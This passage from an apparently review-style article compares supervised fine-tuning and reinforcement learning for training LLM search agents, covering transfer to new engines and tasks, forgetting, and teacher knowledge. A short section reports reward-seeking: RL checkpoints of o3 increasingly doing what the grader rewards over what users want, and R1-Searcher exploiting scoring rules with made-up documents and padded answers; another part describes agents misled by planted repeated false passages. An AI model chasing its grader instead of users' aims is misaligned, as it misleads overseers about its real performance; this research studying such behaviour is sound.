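Zhou and colleagues put OffSeeker's own search cost at zero, but this leaves out the searches used to create its data. At 11.2 tool calls each, the 33,000 trajectories would have required about 370,000 calls. If every call was a search at the same price, they would have cost about $370, slightly more than the GRPO run. Filtered-out attempts, the attempts for DPO and the commercial models' own fees would add to this. Other groups can reuse offline data without paying again, though, and Zhou and colleagues have released theirs.

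Extra demonstrations brought diminishing returns. With 2,000 trajectories, the SFT model scored 19.7% on BrowseComp-ZH, and with more than 16 times as many it scored 24.2%. Online RL after SFT sometimes adds much more. According to scores Zhou and colleagues collected from other projects, it raised the 30-billion-parameter agent WebSailor-v2 from 28.3% to 44.1% on the same benchmark, but DeepDive's 9-billion-parameter agent went from 15.7% to 15.1%.

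## Does a learned search policy carry over to new tools and tasks?

A learned search policy carries over well to a different search engine, but unreliably to a different kind of task. Most of the experiments tested only agents trained with RL, so they don't show whether policies trained with SFT would carry over less well.

### A different search engine

Song and colleagues trained R1-Searcher with a local copy of Wikipedia, then tested the Qwen version on Bamboogle with live Google search. Cover exact match rose from 52.8% to 62.4%, or from 66 correct answers to 78. The agent could evidently use an engine it had never trained with, but the engine was not the only change. Web pages were too long to use directly, so GPT-4o-mini summarised them, and the summaries may have been easier for the agent to use. The live web also contains facts that a 2019 copy of Wikipedia lacks.

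Jin and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, training the 7B base model three times, each time with a different search engine over the same copy of Wikipedia. One engine was BM25, which matches keywords. The other two used E5, a model that compares the meanings of queries and passages; one ran a fast approximate search and the other a slower exact search. They then tested each agent with all three engines and with Google. The table shows exact match on Bamboogle, in per cent.

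| Engine in training | Tested with BM25 | Tested with approximate E5 | Tested with exact E5 | Tested with Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 28.0 | 43.2 | 42.4 | 49.6 |
| Approximate E5 | 24.0 | 40.0 | 44.0 | 52.8 |
| Exact E5 | 31.2 | 40.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

The search engine used in testing affected scores far more than the one used in training. The three agents averaged 27.7% with BM25 and 52.8% with Google, while agents tested with the same engine never differed by more than 7.2 points, or nine questions. Training with an engine gave an agent no clear advantage when tested with it. The agent trained with BM25 scored slightly lower than the agent trained with exact E5 when both were tested with BM25, and both scored 42.4% when tested with exact E5.

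Jin and colleagues also tested the agents on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where their average score rose from 25.9% with exact E5 to 58.2% with Google. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, which probably depend more on reasoning than on looking up facts, the choice of engine made almost no difference.

A policy can also carry over to a different collection of documents. Zhao and colleagues removed the training questions that the usual copy of Wikipedia could not answer, then trained some agents on that copy and others on their repaired version. When both sets were tested on the repaired version, the agents trained with a plain outcome reward scored 45.8% and 46.1%, and the gap was no more than about one point for any of the four training methods. Missing documents had evidently harmed training by making some questions unanswerable, rather than by making the agent dependent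 on one collection.

### How long the agent keeps searching

A better search tool does not fully correct a habit that appears on harder questions. *InfoAgent* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with SFT and then RL. In one version of the RL stage, the agent used the same kind of Wikipedia retriever as Search-R1; in another, it used a tool that searches the live web, writes a short extract from each page and lets the agent open pages. The table shows percentage accuracy and the average number of tool calls on BrowseComp.

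| Tool in training | Tool in the test | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | Calls on BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia retriever | Wikipedia retriever | 1.0 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| Wikipedia retriever | Web tool | 6.7 | 14.3 | 33.0 | 20.0 |
| Web tool | Web tool | 10.0 | 18.7 | 35.3 | 33.5 |

Switching to the web tool produced most of the improvement without further training. But the agent trained with the Wikipedia retriever still made only 20 calls per BrowseComp question, versus 33.5 for the agent trained on the web. During training with the Wikipedia retriever, extra calls rarely led to more correct answers, so training did little to reward persistence. The agent trained on the web was more accurate by 3.3 points on BrowseComp and 2.3 points on xbench-DeepSearch.

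Zhao and colleagues' experiments with search limits support the same conclusion. None of their four training methods gained more than 0.3 points when the agent could make more searches in the test than in training. Their multi-hop questions rarely need more than eight searches, though, so a larger limit could not have helped much.

A change of language was a smaller obstacle. Zhang and colleagues used only English training data, yet RL raised the full InfoAgent's accuracy on the Chinese BrowseComp-ZH from 17.0% to 29.2%. This 12.2-point gain was slightly larger than the 10.6-point gain on the English BrowseComp. Qwen3 could already read Chinese, so the agent only had to transfer its way of searching.

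### When the results repeat a falsehood

Moving from a local Wikipedia index to Google usually gives an agent better results. But search results can also be worse than those in training, for instance when many websites copy the same error. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tested this with 1,114 multi-hop questions over Wikipedia. For each question, they added up to eight passages that repeated one false answer in different words, and left the passage with the real evidence in place. They then counted how often an agent switched to the false answer on questions it had previously answered correctly. The table shows these rates, in per cent, for five 7-billion-parameter models.

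| Agent | Switched with one false passage | Switched with eight | Found the real evidence with eight | Accuracy with eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.9 | 58.8 | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| Search-R1 | 46.0 | 69.1 | 13.3 | 6.8 |
| ReSearch | 43.5 | 68.9 | 20.9 | 9.4 |
| R1-Searcher | 33.3 | 61.9 | 21.0 | 12.5 |
| EchoSpec | 14.3 | 28.9 | 25.8 | 16.7 |

Ordinary search training did not protect agents against repeated false claims. Yang and colleagues also argue that RL makes agents more likely to follow repeated claims, but the evidence is mixed. Search-R1 switched answers more often than the untrained model, while R1-Searcher did only three points worse than the untrained model with eight false passages and better with one. All three ordinary RL agents in the table also found the real evidence more often than the untrained model.

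The false passages work mainly by keeping the agent from finding the real evidence. They fill the top search results, and the agent stops once it reads a passage that states an answer. Search-R1's average number of searches fell from 2.49 to 1.89. A similar model that Yang and colleagues trained switched in 34% of cases when it had retrieved the real evidence and in 82% when it had not. Seeing the evidence may not explain the whole gap, because questions with easily found evidence may also be easier to answer. Searching more did not solve the problem, as Search-R1 still switched 55.5% of the time when forced to continue for at least three turns.

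Stopping at the first stated answer works well on a clean copy of Wikipedia, where such passages are usually right. In EchoSpec, Yang and colleagues made this habit unreliable by training the agent on collections with repeated true claims, repeated false claims, altered evidence and missing evidence. They used SFT on examples of searching past the repeated claims, then RL. The agent resisted false passages about as well with two search engines it had not used in training. With eight false passages, it switched to the false answer 29.4% of the time with BGE, another engine that compares meanings, and 25.1% with BM25. However, its accuracy under these conditions was only 16.7%, so it often failed to find the right answer even when it avoided the false one.

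Unreliable results can also harm an agent during training. *SOAR* (2026) added contradictory information to the training environment for questions that the model could answer from memory. The scores of Search-R1 and another agent, IKEA, fell by an average of 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the noise taught them to rely more on memory. The score of an agent trained with SOAR's own method, which accounts for an answer's source, fell by 0.019.

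### From search to shopping and housework

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, changed the task itself. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO in one of five text environments and then tested them in all five:

- SearchQA asks factual questions and provides a search engine.
- WebShop asks the agent to find and buy a suitable product on a shopping site.
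- TextCraft asks for items made from Minecraft recipes.
- ALFWorld sets household chores, such as heating an object and putting it away.
- BabyAI asks the agent to move around a grid and handle objects.

The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's average score over eight attempts at each task, out of 100.

| Trained in | SearchQA | WebShop | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
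| None | 31.2 | 28.6 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| SearchQA | 46.1 | 47.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| WebShop | 33.3 | 86.5 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| TextCraft | 32.2 | 38.3 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 29.6 | 34.3 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 29.4 | 10.3 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points and the BabyAI score by 13.3, but lowered the ALFWorld score by 9.8. Search skills are most likely to help in WebShop, where the agent has to type queries and pick out details from long pages. In one example, the untrained model pastes the whole shopping instruction into the search bar and gets many irrelevant products, while the trained model searches for the key details and chooses the right item.

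The other results make this explanation less certain. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 7.7 points on WebShop after search training, but 13.1 after training on BabyAI, which has no search engine. For the 7-billion-parameter model, BabyAI training lowered the WebShop score by 18.3 points. Xi and colleagues suggest that the BabyAI agent came to depend on the list of valid actions the environment supplies at every step. Search training also raised the BabyAI score, but this is weak evidence of an effect specific to search, because training in any of the other environments raised that score by 6 to 13 points. Some of these gains probably come from practice at acting over several turns.

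Almost nothing transferred in the other direction. Training on WebShop, TextCraft, ALFWorld or BabyAI changed the 7-billion-parameter model's SearchQA score by at most 2.1 points. In one example, an agent trained on ALFWorld repeats nearly the same query and gets the same results each time, while the agent trained on SearchQA makes its query more specific and eventually finds the answer.

On average, the 7-billion-parameter models gained 41.5 points in the environment they were trained in and 3.4 points in each of the others, a carry-over of about 8%. Training only on SearchQA gave a carry-over of 40%, partly because the gain on SearchQA itself was small. For comparison, Search-R1's carry-over to new question-answering datasets was 78% to 88%.

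Training also carried over better across difficulty levels than across tasks. When Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model only on the easier half of the SearchQA training questions, its score on the hard test questions rose from 10.4% to 21.1%. Training on the harder half raised the score to 27.0%.

### Training on several tasks

Xi and colleagues also trained agents in two environments, one after the other. Agents that learned search first kept most of that skill. They scored 46.1 on SearchQA before further training in one of the other four environments, and between 42.9 and 46.2 afterwards.

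Agents that learned search second did less well. Their SearchQA scores ranged from 38.8 to 44.7, below the 46.1 of the agent trained on search alone. For search, this contradicts Xi and colleagues' statement that training in sequence matches or exceeds training in one environment. The agents mostly kept what they had learned first, but the one trained first on TextCraft lost 9.3 points there.

The order of training also affected performance on tasks that were in neither stage. An agent trained on ALFWorld scored 72.9 on BabyAI, but its score fell to 49.7 after further training on WebShop, below the untrained model's 67.0. An agent can therefore keep its performance on both training tasks and still get worse at another task.

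Mixed training draws tasks from all five environments throughout, so rewards from one can correct damage done by training in another. Its final scores were close to those from training in all five environments in sequence, although the agent forgot more about search and housework in the long sequences. Both approaches produce an agent that can handle several tasks, largely by training it on those tasks, so they provide less evidence about how it would handle a sixth environment.

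All of these experiments used GRPO. Xi and colleagues did not train a comparable agent with SFT, so their results cannot show whether RL transfers better or forgets less than SFT.

### What search training can cost

Training on search can make a model worse at tasks that don't need search. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent trained the search agent for its assistant Yuanbao. Training the company's Hunyuan3 model with GRPO on search tasks alone raised the average reward on Tencent's multi-hop search test from 0.50 to 0.83, but lowered scores on 15 of 18 benchmarks in coding, mathematics, science and logical reasoning.

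Most of the losses were small, and the average was about 2 points. Individual results were noisy. On one mathematics benchmark, the score rose by 2.4 points in English and fell by 8.0 in Chinese. But if each benchmark had independently been equally likely to rise or fall, the probability of at least 15 moving in the same direction would have been less than 1%. Some of the benchmarks overlap, which weakens this calculation, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern.

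Chen, Liu and colleagues' remedy was to continue the search training while teaching the model other subjects through on-policy distillation. They first used RL to train four copies of the original model as teachers, one each for mathematics, coding, logic and science. In the next stage, each batch contained both search tasks and general questions. For search tasks the model still learned from its rewards. For general questions it wrote its own answer, and the teacher for that subject supplied an advantage for every token:

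$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the model that wrote the answer. If it gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher would have given it 0.4, the advantage is +0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities were 0.4 and 0.1, the advantage is −1.39 and training makes it less likely. This lets the teacher correct individual steps in the model's own answer, which GRPO cannot do.

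For comparison, the researchers trained another version on the same mixture of tasks using only GRPO. The table shows average percentage accuracy in each subject, calculated from the 18 benchmark scores.

| Subject | Original model | RL on search only | Then RL on the mixture | Then RL on search and distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (2 benchmarks) | 43.7 | 42.8 | 45.3 | 46.9 |
| Mathematics (8) | 36.1 | 33.5 | 33.6 | 36.9 |
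| Science (4) | 45.5 | 44.8 | 43.3 | 46.8 |
| Logical reasoning (4) | 35.5 | 33.1 | 32.3 | 40.2 |
| All 18 | 38.9 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 40.9 |

Distillation more than made up for the average loss. The distilled agent also kept its search skills, scoring higher than the agent trained with RL on search alone on three of the five search tests and slightly lower on the other two. Its lead over the original model does not show that learning to search improved its reasoning, because the teachers had received extra training in these subjects. RL on the mixture improved coding but left the overall average unchanged, so adding other subjects to the training was not enough alone.

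These losses seem to conflict with the common view that RL causes little forgetting. Xi and colleagues share that view and use it to explain why their agents kept earlier skills, but they mostly measured skills that the agents had recently practised. The Tencent team measured abilities that search training never exercised. The amount of training may also matter, since mathematics scores barely changed after either RL or SFT in Zhai and colleagues' experiment with 200 search questions.

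The claim can also be read as a comparison with SFT. A loss of 2 points is much smaller than SFT's drop in Chu and colleagues' navigation task, and RL could still cause less forgetting than SFT on the same search data. The Tencent team did not train an SFT version to test this.

RL can also make a model less likely to abstain when it lacks an answer. Yang and colleagues removed the evidence for a set of questions and told the model that it could abstain. Qwen2.5-7B abstained 47% of the time before training, but only 3% to 14% of the time after 100 steps of RL with an exact-match reward. Not all of the lost abstention was useful, since the models they tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often without the evidence than with it.

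### Learning what earns reward

RL might carry more than search habits from one task to another. A model could also learn to work out what its grader rewards and provide that. This strategy could score well in search, coding and many other tasks, even where the grader rewards something other than what users want.

Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one RL run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded, which suggests that RL had strengthened a general tendency to seek reward.

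*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a mathematical account of how such traits spread. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. When training covers many tools, a trick that works with only one search engine gets less reinforcement than a strategy that works with all of them. Both careful checking of evidence and reward-seeking could spread this way.

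Neither study is specific to search. The shortcuts that Song and colleagues saw, such as made-up documents and padded answers, exploited particular scoring rules and do not show that R1-Searcher had learned to reason about its grader. But if the prediction holds for search agents, training on a wider range of tools and tasks could strengthen reward-seeking along with useful search skills. If the same kind of grader marked the new tasks, higher scores on them would not show which of the two had improved.

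## Why might learning from one's own attempts generalise better?

The best-supported explanation is that training a model on fresh samples of its own text usually changes it less than training it to copy someone else's text, so it loses fewer of the abilities it already had. This does little to explain how RL adds new abilities. In search, copying has another weakness, because the demonstrator knows different facts from the learner and so needs different searches.

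### Supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient

The SFT update has the same form as the RL update, but with a peculiar reward. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the gradient for a single demonstration $y^*$ as an average over text that the model would write itself:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

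The term $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ is a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for anything else, including a correct answer worded differently. The division by $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ has no counterpart in RL. If the model would write the demonstration once in a million attempts, RL with this reward would almost never learn from it. SFT multiplies the reward for that rare success by a million, so the demonstration gets the same weight however unlikely the model was to write it.

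The model gives every possible next token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the demonstrated token has probability $p$, SFT pushes its score up with a strength of $1-p$, so the least likely demonstrated tokens get the strongest push. Wu, Zhou and colleagues argue that this makes training unstable and fits the model to rare wordings. They call the gradients for unlikely text excessively large, although the push on a token's score never exceeds 1.

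Their correction, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the probability that the model currently gives it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DFT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t})\big)\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t})\Big]$$

The symbol sg means the training program treats the factor as a constant. The push becomes $p(1-p)$, so DFT learns mainly from tokens to which the model already assigns substantial probability.

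| Probability of the demonstrated token | Push under SFT | Push under DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

DFT did better than SFT in mathematics. Wu, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 problems with worked solutions. Its average score over five tests rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with SFT and to 31.6% with DFT. When they trained it on about 140,000 of its own correct solutions, it reached 24.0% with SFT and 35.4% with DFT. It reached 32.0% with GRPO.

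These results support the theory less than they appear to. The derivation concerns the probability of the whole text, but when Wu, Zhou and colleagues weighted the loss by that probability, the model scored 15.8%, no better than before training. The version that works weights each token separately, which follows the derivation less closely. Ren and colleagues point out that the solutions varied in quality, so DFT may have helped partly by ignoring bad ones. The tests also sampled answers according to the model's probabilities, which favours a method that makes those probabilities more extreme.

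On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, SFT raised the score from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. A model assigns low probability to facts it has not learned, and DFT gives low-probability text little weight.

A search agent can read the fact in its search results, so this may affect its decisions to search more than its answers. Suppose a learner is wrongly sure that George III was the last Hanoverian king, and gives only a 2% probability to the token that opens a search query in the demonstration. DFT would give that token 2% of its usual weight, although it is the one the learner most needs to learn. Wu, Zhou and colleagues did not test this. Yu and colleagues make the general point in their survey that probability alone cannot distinguish a hard step from noise. RankTuner, a later method, instead gives extra weight to unlikely tokens at points where the model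 is confident of something else.

### When the two methods coincide

SFT on the model's own correct attempts is a different case, because its first update points in the same direction as RL's. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. With a reward of 1 or 0, the expected reward is $p$, and the RL gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,p=\sum_{y\ \mathrm{correct}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

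Now suppose we sample rollouts, discard the wrong ones and train by SFT on one correct rollout per question. Each correct rollout turns up with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/p$, so the expected SFT gradient is

$$\sum_{y\ \mathrm{correct}}\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\,p$$

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves a more general version. The two gradients differ only in how much weight they give each question. GRPO has its own weighting because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in a large group. The table gives the factor that multiplies $\nabla_\theta\,p$, ignoring differences in length.

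| Chance of a correct answer | RL with the raw reward | GRPO, large groups | SFT on one correct rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

At $p=0.5$, GRPO and SFT have the same expected gradient. If the SFT data instead contains every correct rollout from a fixed number of attempts, easy questions supply more examples and SFT matches raw-reward RL at every $p$, apart from the overall step size. The KL penalty does not affect the comparison at the first step, because the model still matches the reference.

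The extra weight on hard questions may do some harm. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* attributes RL's advantage to an implicit filter that favours questions of medium difficulty, and improves SFT by removing hard examples before training. Consistent with this, Hou and colleagues found that SFT on about 10,000 mathematics problems that the model had solved during RL gave better scores outside mathematics than SFT on a larger set that also included problems it had not solved.

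The methods diverge after the first step. Suppose a model faces many similar questions, answering from memory half the time and searching the other half. It is right 30% of the time from memory and 60% of the time after a search, so two-thirds of its correct attempts contain a search. If SFT on those correct attempts changes only how often the model searches, the model will learn to search two-thirds of the time, and more passes over the same data will not increase that share. If the model instead makes new attempts after each round and trains on the correct ones, searches will appear in 80% of the next set of correct attempts and 89% of the one after that. Accuracy stops at 50% with the fixed data but approaches 60% with fresh data.

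Some training setups need fresher data than others. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning (2026)* used SFT on a model's current output to shorten its reasoning. With new samples at every step, the model's responses became much shorter and accuracy held. With only seven refreshes over the equivalent of 350 steps, the responses shortened a little and accuracy fell substantially. However, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, note that self-training has often worked with infrequent refreshes, and that theory does not yet explain this well.

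RL also learns from failures and usually limits the size of each update. Experiments on forgetting help to separate these features from fresh sampling.

### Staying close to the starting model

"RL's razor" is Shenfeld and colleagues' name for the idea that, among the many ways to succeed at a new task, RL tends to find one close to the original model. RL can only reinforce text that the model already produces, whereas supervised fine-tuning can train it on demonstrations containing any text.

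The KL divergence measures how far a policy is from the original. Of all the policies that always answer a question correctly, the closest to the original is the original restricted to its own correct answers. Its divergence is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the original answers correctly. This is 0.7 when $p$ is 0.5 and 2.3 when $p$ is 0.1. A policy that always writes one particular demonstration, which the original would write once in a million attempts, has a divergence of 13.8. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL converges to the closest always-correct policy, but their proof assumes conditions that neural networks don't generally meet.

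One test of the idea used a small network that had learned to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The network was then trained further on the digits alone, and any answer with the same parity as the pictured digit counted as correct. Under RL, the network could keep answering "4" for a picture of a 4. In one version of SFT, it had to learn to answer "0" for every even digit and "1" for every odd one. The network learned the task under both methods, but SFT did more damage to its ability to recognise clothing.

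The KL divergence between the original and trained networks, measured on the digits, predicted this damage whatever the training method. A simple curve accounted for 96% of the variation, while no measure of weight change accounted for more than 58%. Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated the correct labels closest to the network's original answers and found that SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL.

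They found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which they trained on mathematics, science questions and tool use with many different settings. RL improved performance on each new task with almost no loss on six other benchmarks, while SFT reduced scores on those benchmarks more as performance on the new task improved. The KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

On the science questions, they also tested the effects of fresh sampling and learning from failures separately. RL that gave correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, with no penalties, amounts to SFT on the model's current correct answers, and it behaved like GRPO. A method that trained on fixed examples of both right and wrong answers behaved like SFT. Fresh sampling therefore protected old abilities whether or not mistakes were penalised.

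Chen, Razin and colleagues reached the same conclusion with larger models in *Retaining by Doing* (2025). For SFT, the models copied correct answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3. The table gives the gain on the task used for training and the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement. The version of REINFORCE used here trains the models on correct answers only.

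| Model and training task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss | REINFORCE: gain | REINFORCE: loss | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
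| Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 11.9 | −0.1 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO's comparison of right and wrong attempts evidently helped the models learn, most of all on Countdown, but REINFORCE, which makes no such comparison, preserved their other abilities nearly as well. The KL penalty and clipping, which limit the updates, mattered less. Removing the penalty made little difference except when the Llama models learned to follow instructions, and clipping had no effect because each update came immediately after sampling.

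Some of the losses under SFT may be changes of habit rather than lost knowledge. After SFT on Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on a test of ordinary chat fell from 41.6% to 0%, which suggests that it was answering everyday requests as if they were number puzzles. Some losses may also be temporary, because Ren and colleagues found that scores on other tasks can dip early in SFT and recover later, and both teams trained their main SFT models for at most two passes.

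In their most informative comparison for search agents, Chen, Razin and colleagues tested two kinds of SFT on a model's own correct answers. The model forgot a lot when all the answers were written before training began. When it instead wrote new answers at the start of each pass, it matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. Training on a model's own attempts is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting if they all come from a single early round, as they do in ordinary rejection sampling.

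This is a problem for the simplest version of RL's razor, because the untrained model's correct answers are samples from the closest always-correct policy. A likely reason is that repeated passes over a limited sample teach the model those particular texts rather than the whole range of its correct answers. But distance from the original model only partly explains forgetting. When Qwen-2.5-1.5B was trained on general knowledge, SFT on its own initial answers moved it less than SFT on Llama's answers (a KL divergence of 3.0 against 9.2) but lowered its scores on other tasks more (by 14.0 points against 11.9). Across Chen, Razin and colleagues' smaller models, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52.

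Another account of why fresh samples help uses the two directions of the KL divergence. SFT minimises the model's divergence from its target, averaged over demonstrations, so the model has to cover everything in them. RL averages over the model's own output, so it can leave whatever already works unchanged. In a simulation with bell curves, RL protected old knowledge only when the model had separate curves for old and new knowledge. With a single curve, RL forgot slightly more than SFT. RL also began to forget when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

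If the benefit comes from fresh sampling, SFT on better data should bring some of it. In both teams' experiments, models trained with SFT on text from RL runs forgot almost as little as models trained with RL. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, instead rewrite existing demonstrations to resemble the model's own text, and report better generalisation than with DPO.

Ren and colleagues point out that many comparisons of SFT and RL measure only whether a model keeps old abilities, not whether it gains new ones. How close a model stays to its starting point can explain why SFT destroyed an existing ability in Chu and colleagues' navigation task, but it can't explain why Search-R1 improved on datasets it had not trained on, because staying close to the original model doesn't by itself improve performance.

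Closeness might still help a search agent indirectly by preserving the variety of its queries, which RL kept and SFT reduced in Zhai and colleagues' experiment. But it offers no guarantee, since RL on search still lowered Tencent's model's scores in other subjects. The coverage of solution methods that Hou and colleagues proposed explains gains on new tasks more directly.

### The demonstrator's knowledge

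As the MMSearch-R1 comparison suggested, a demonstrator with more knowledge than the learner can skip searches the learner needs. If it can recall that William IV was the last Hanoverian king, it can look up the date of his death without first searching for his name, but a learner that copies this and recalls George III instead will look up the wrong man. A demonstrator may also search for facts the learner can already recall. In principle, RL avoids both problems because the learner trains on its own attempts.

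In *Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra knowledge makes a teacher undervalue a search. They took 698 search steps by a 3-billion-parameter agent on HotpotQA questions and used a frozen copy of the same kind of agent as the teacher. They scored each search by how likely the teacher was to write the same query, once with a relevant fact in its prompt and once without. They judged a search useful if hiding that fact in the search results made the agent's final answer worse.

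Of the 396 useful searches, 251 (63.4%) got a lower score when the teacher had the fact. The two scorings differed only in whether the teacher had the fact, so this is direct evidence that a teacher's knowledge can bias its scores against searches the student needs.

Sun and colleagues then adapted the feedback to the student. Before a search, they had the student try 32 times to state the relevant fact from memory, and used its confidence to estimate how reliably it could recall it. Training relied more on a teacher that had the fact when recall was reliable, and more on a teacher with instructions to find evidence when it was not. The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter model, averaged over the usual seven test sets.

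| Teacher feedback | Exact match | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher has the fact | 41.2% | 1.92 |
| Teacher seeks evidence | 43.3% | 2.97 |
| Fixed mixture, 20% and 80% | 41.3% | 2.13 |
| Mixture adapted to the student | 43.9% | 2.22 |

Adapting the feedback mainly reduced the number of searches. It raised accuracy by only 0.6 points over the evidence-seeking teacher, which used nearly all of its three permitted searches. The fixed mixture's low score is hard to explain, since 80% of its feedback came from the same teacher. Some of these differences may therefore be noise.

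The students in this experiment learned from their own attempts, whereas Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding What Your Teacher Already Knows*, tested a similar idea with copied trajectories. They generated questions from linked entities, such as people and places, with a method adapted from OffSeeker. In one version, they used only entities that the teacher said were unfamiliar. They then trained students by SFT on equal numbers of trajectories from each version and tested them three times on 130 BrowseComp questions.

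| Teacher | Increase in the teacher's turns | Student accuracy, any entities | Student accuracy, unfamiliar entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 35% | 33.1% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2% | 25.9% | 32.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 22% | 55.1% | 63.6% |

Removing familiar entities raised all three students' scores by 6 to 8 points. But the new questions were also harder, at least for GLM-5.1, which answered 64.9% of them correctly with search, compared with 76.9% of the originals. Harder questions might be better practice regardless of what the teacher knows. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took barely more turns and its student still gained 6 points, so more searching by the teacher does not fully explain the gains.

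The filter is also imprecise. Without tools, Kimi-K3 still answered 57% of questions that started from an entity it had labelled unfamiliar, compared with 84% for entities it had labelled familiar.

A stronger model may therefore be a worse teacher of search. *Beyond Outcome Rewards (2026)* reports that leading models often narrow the possible answers to a few from memory, then search only to confirm them. Its researchers chose GPT-OSS-120B as their teacher partly because it knows less about subjects such as the arts. They justify this choice by the models' behaviour and tool use, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of students trained by different teachers.

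Even if teacher and learner know the same things, RL gives the learner practice at recovering from its own bad queries, which should matter more in longer searches. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent trained to copy demonstrations has a 5% chance at each step of reaching a situation that none of them covers. It would avoid such situations in 81% of 4-step searches but only 21% of 30-step searches. The argument is plausible, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses (2026)* describes a shift towards having teachers comment on situations that the student reaches. However, none of the search comparisons described so far measures how much of RL's lead comes from this kind of practice.

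The idea that differences in knowledge explain RL's lead over SFT in search is also conjecture. Sun and colleagues and Liu and colleagues show that the teacher's knowledge matters, but neither team tested whether correcting for it closes the gap between SFT and RL trained on the same questions. Differences in knowledge cannot be the main cause in some earlier comparisons. Search-R1's rejection-sampling baseline learned from the model's own correct attempts, and R1-Searcher's SFT examples came from a model of the same family and size, yet RL still scored higher in both. The explanation is more plausible for MMSearch-R1 and MemSearcher, where the SFT students copied much stronger models.

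## What does each method add when they are combined?

Most agents built for long web searches are trained with SFT first and RL second. SFT teaches the agent to use its tools and to keep searching. RL then raises its success rate, by anywhere from almost nothing to more than ten percentage points, and the choice of training questions seems to explain much of the difference.

### Why long searches start with demonstrations

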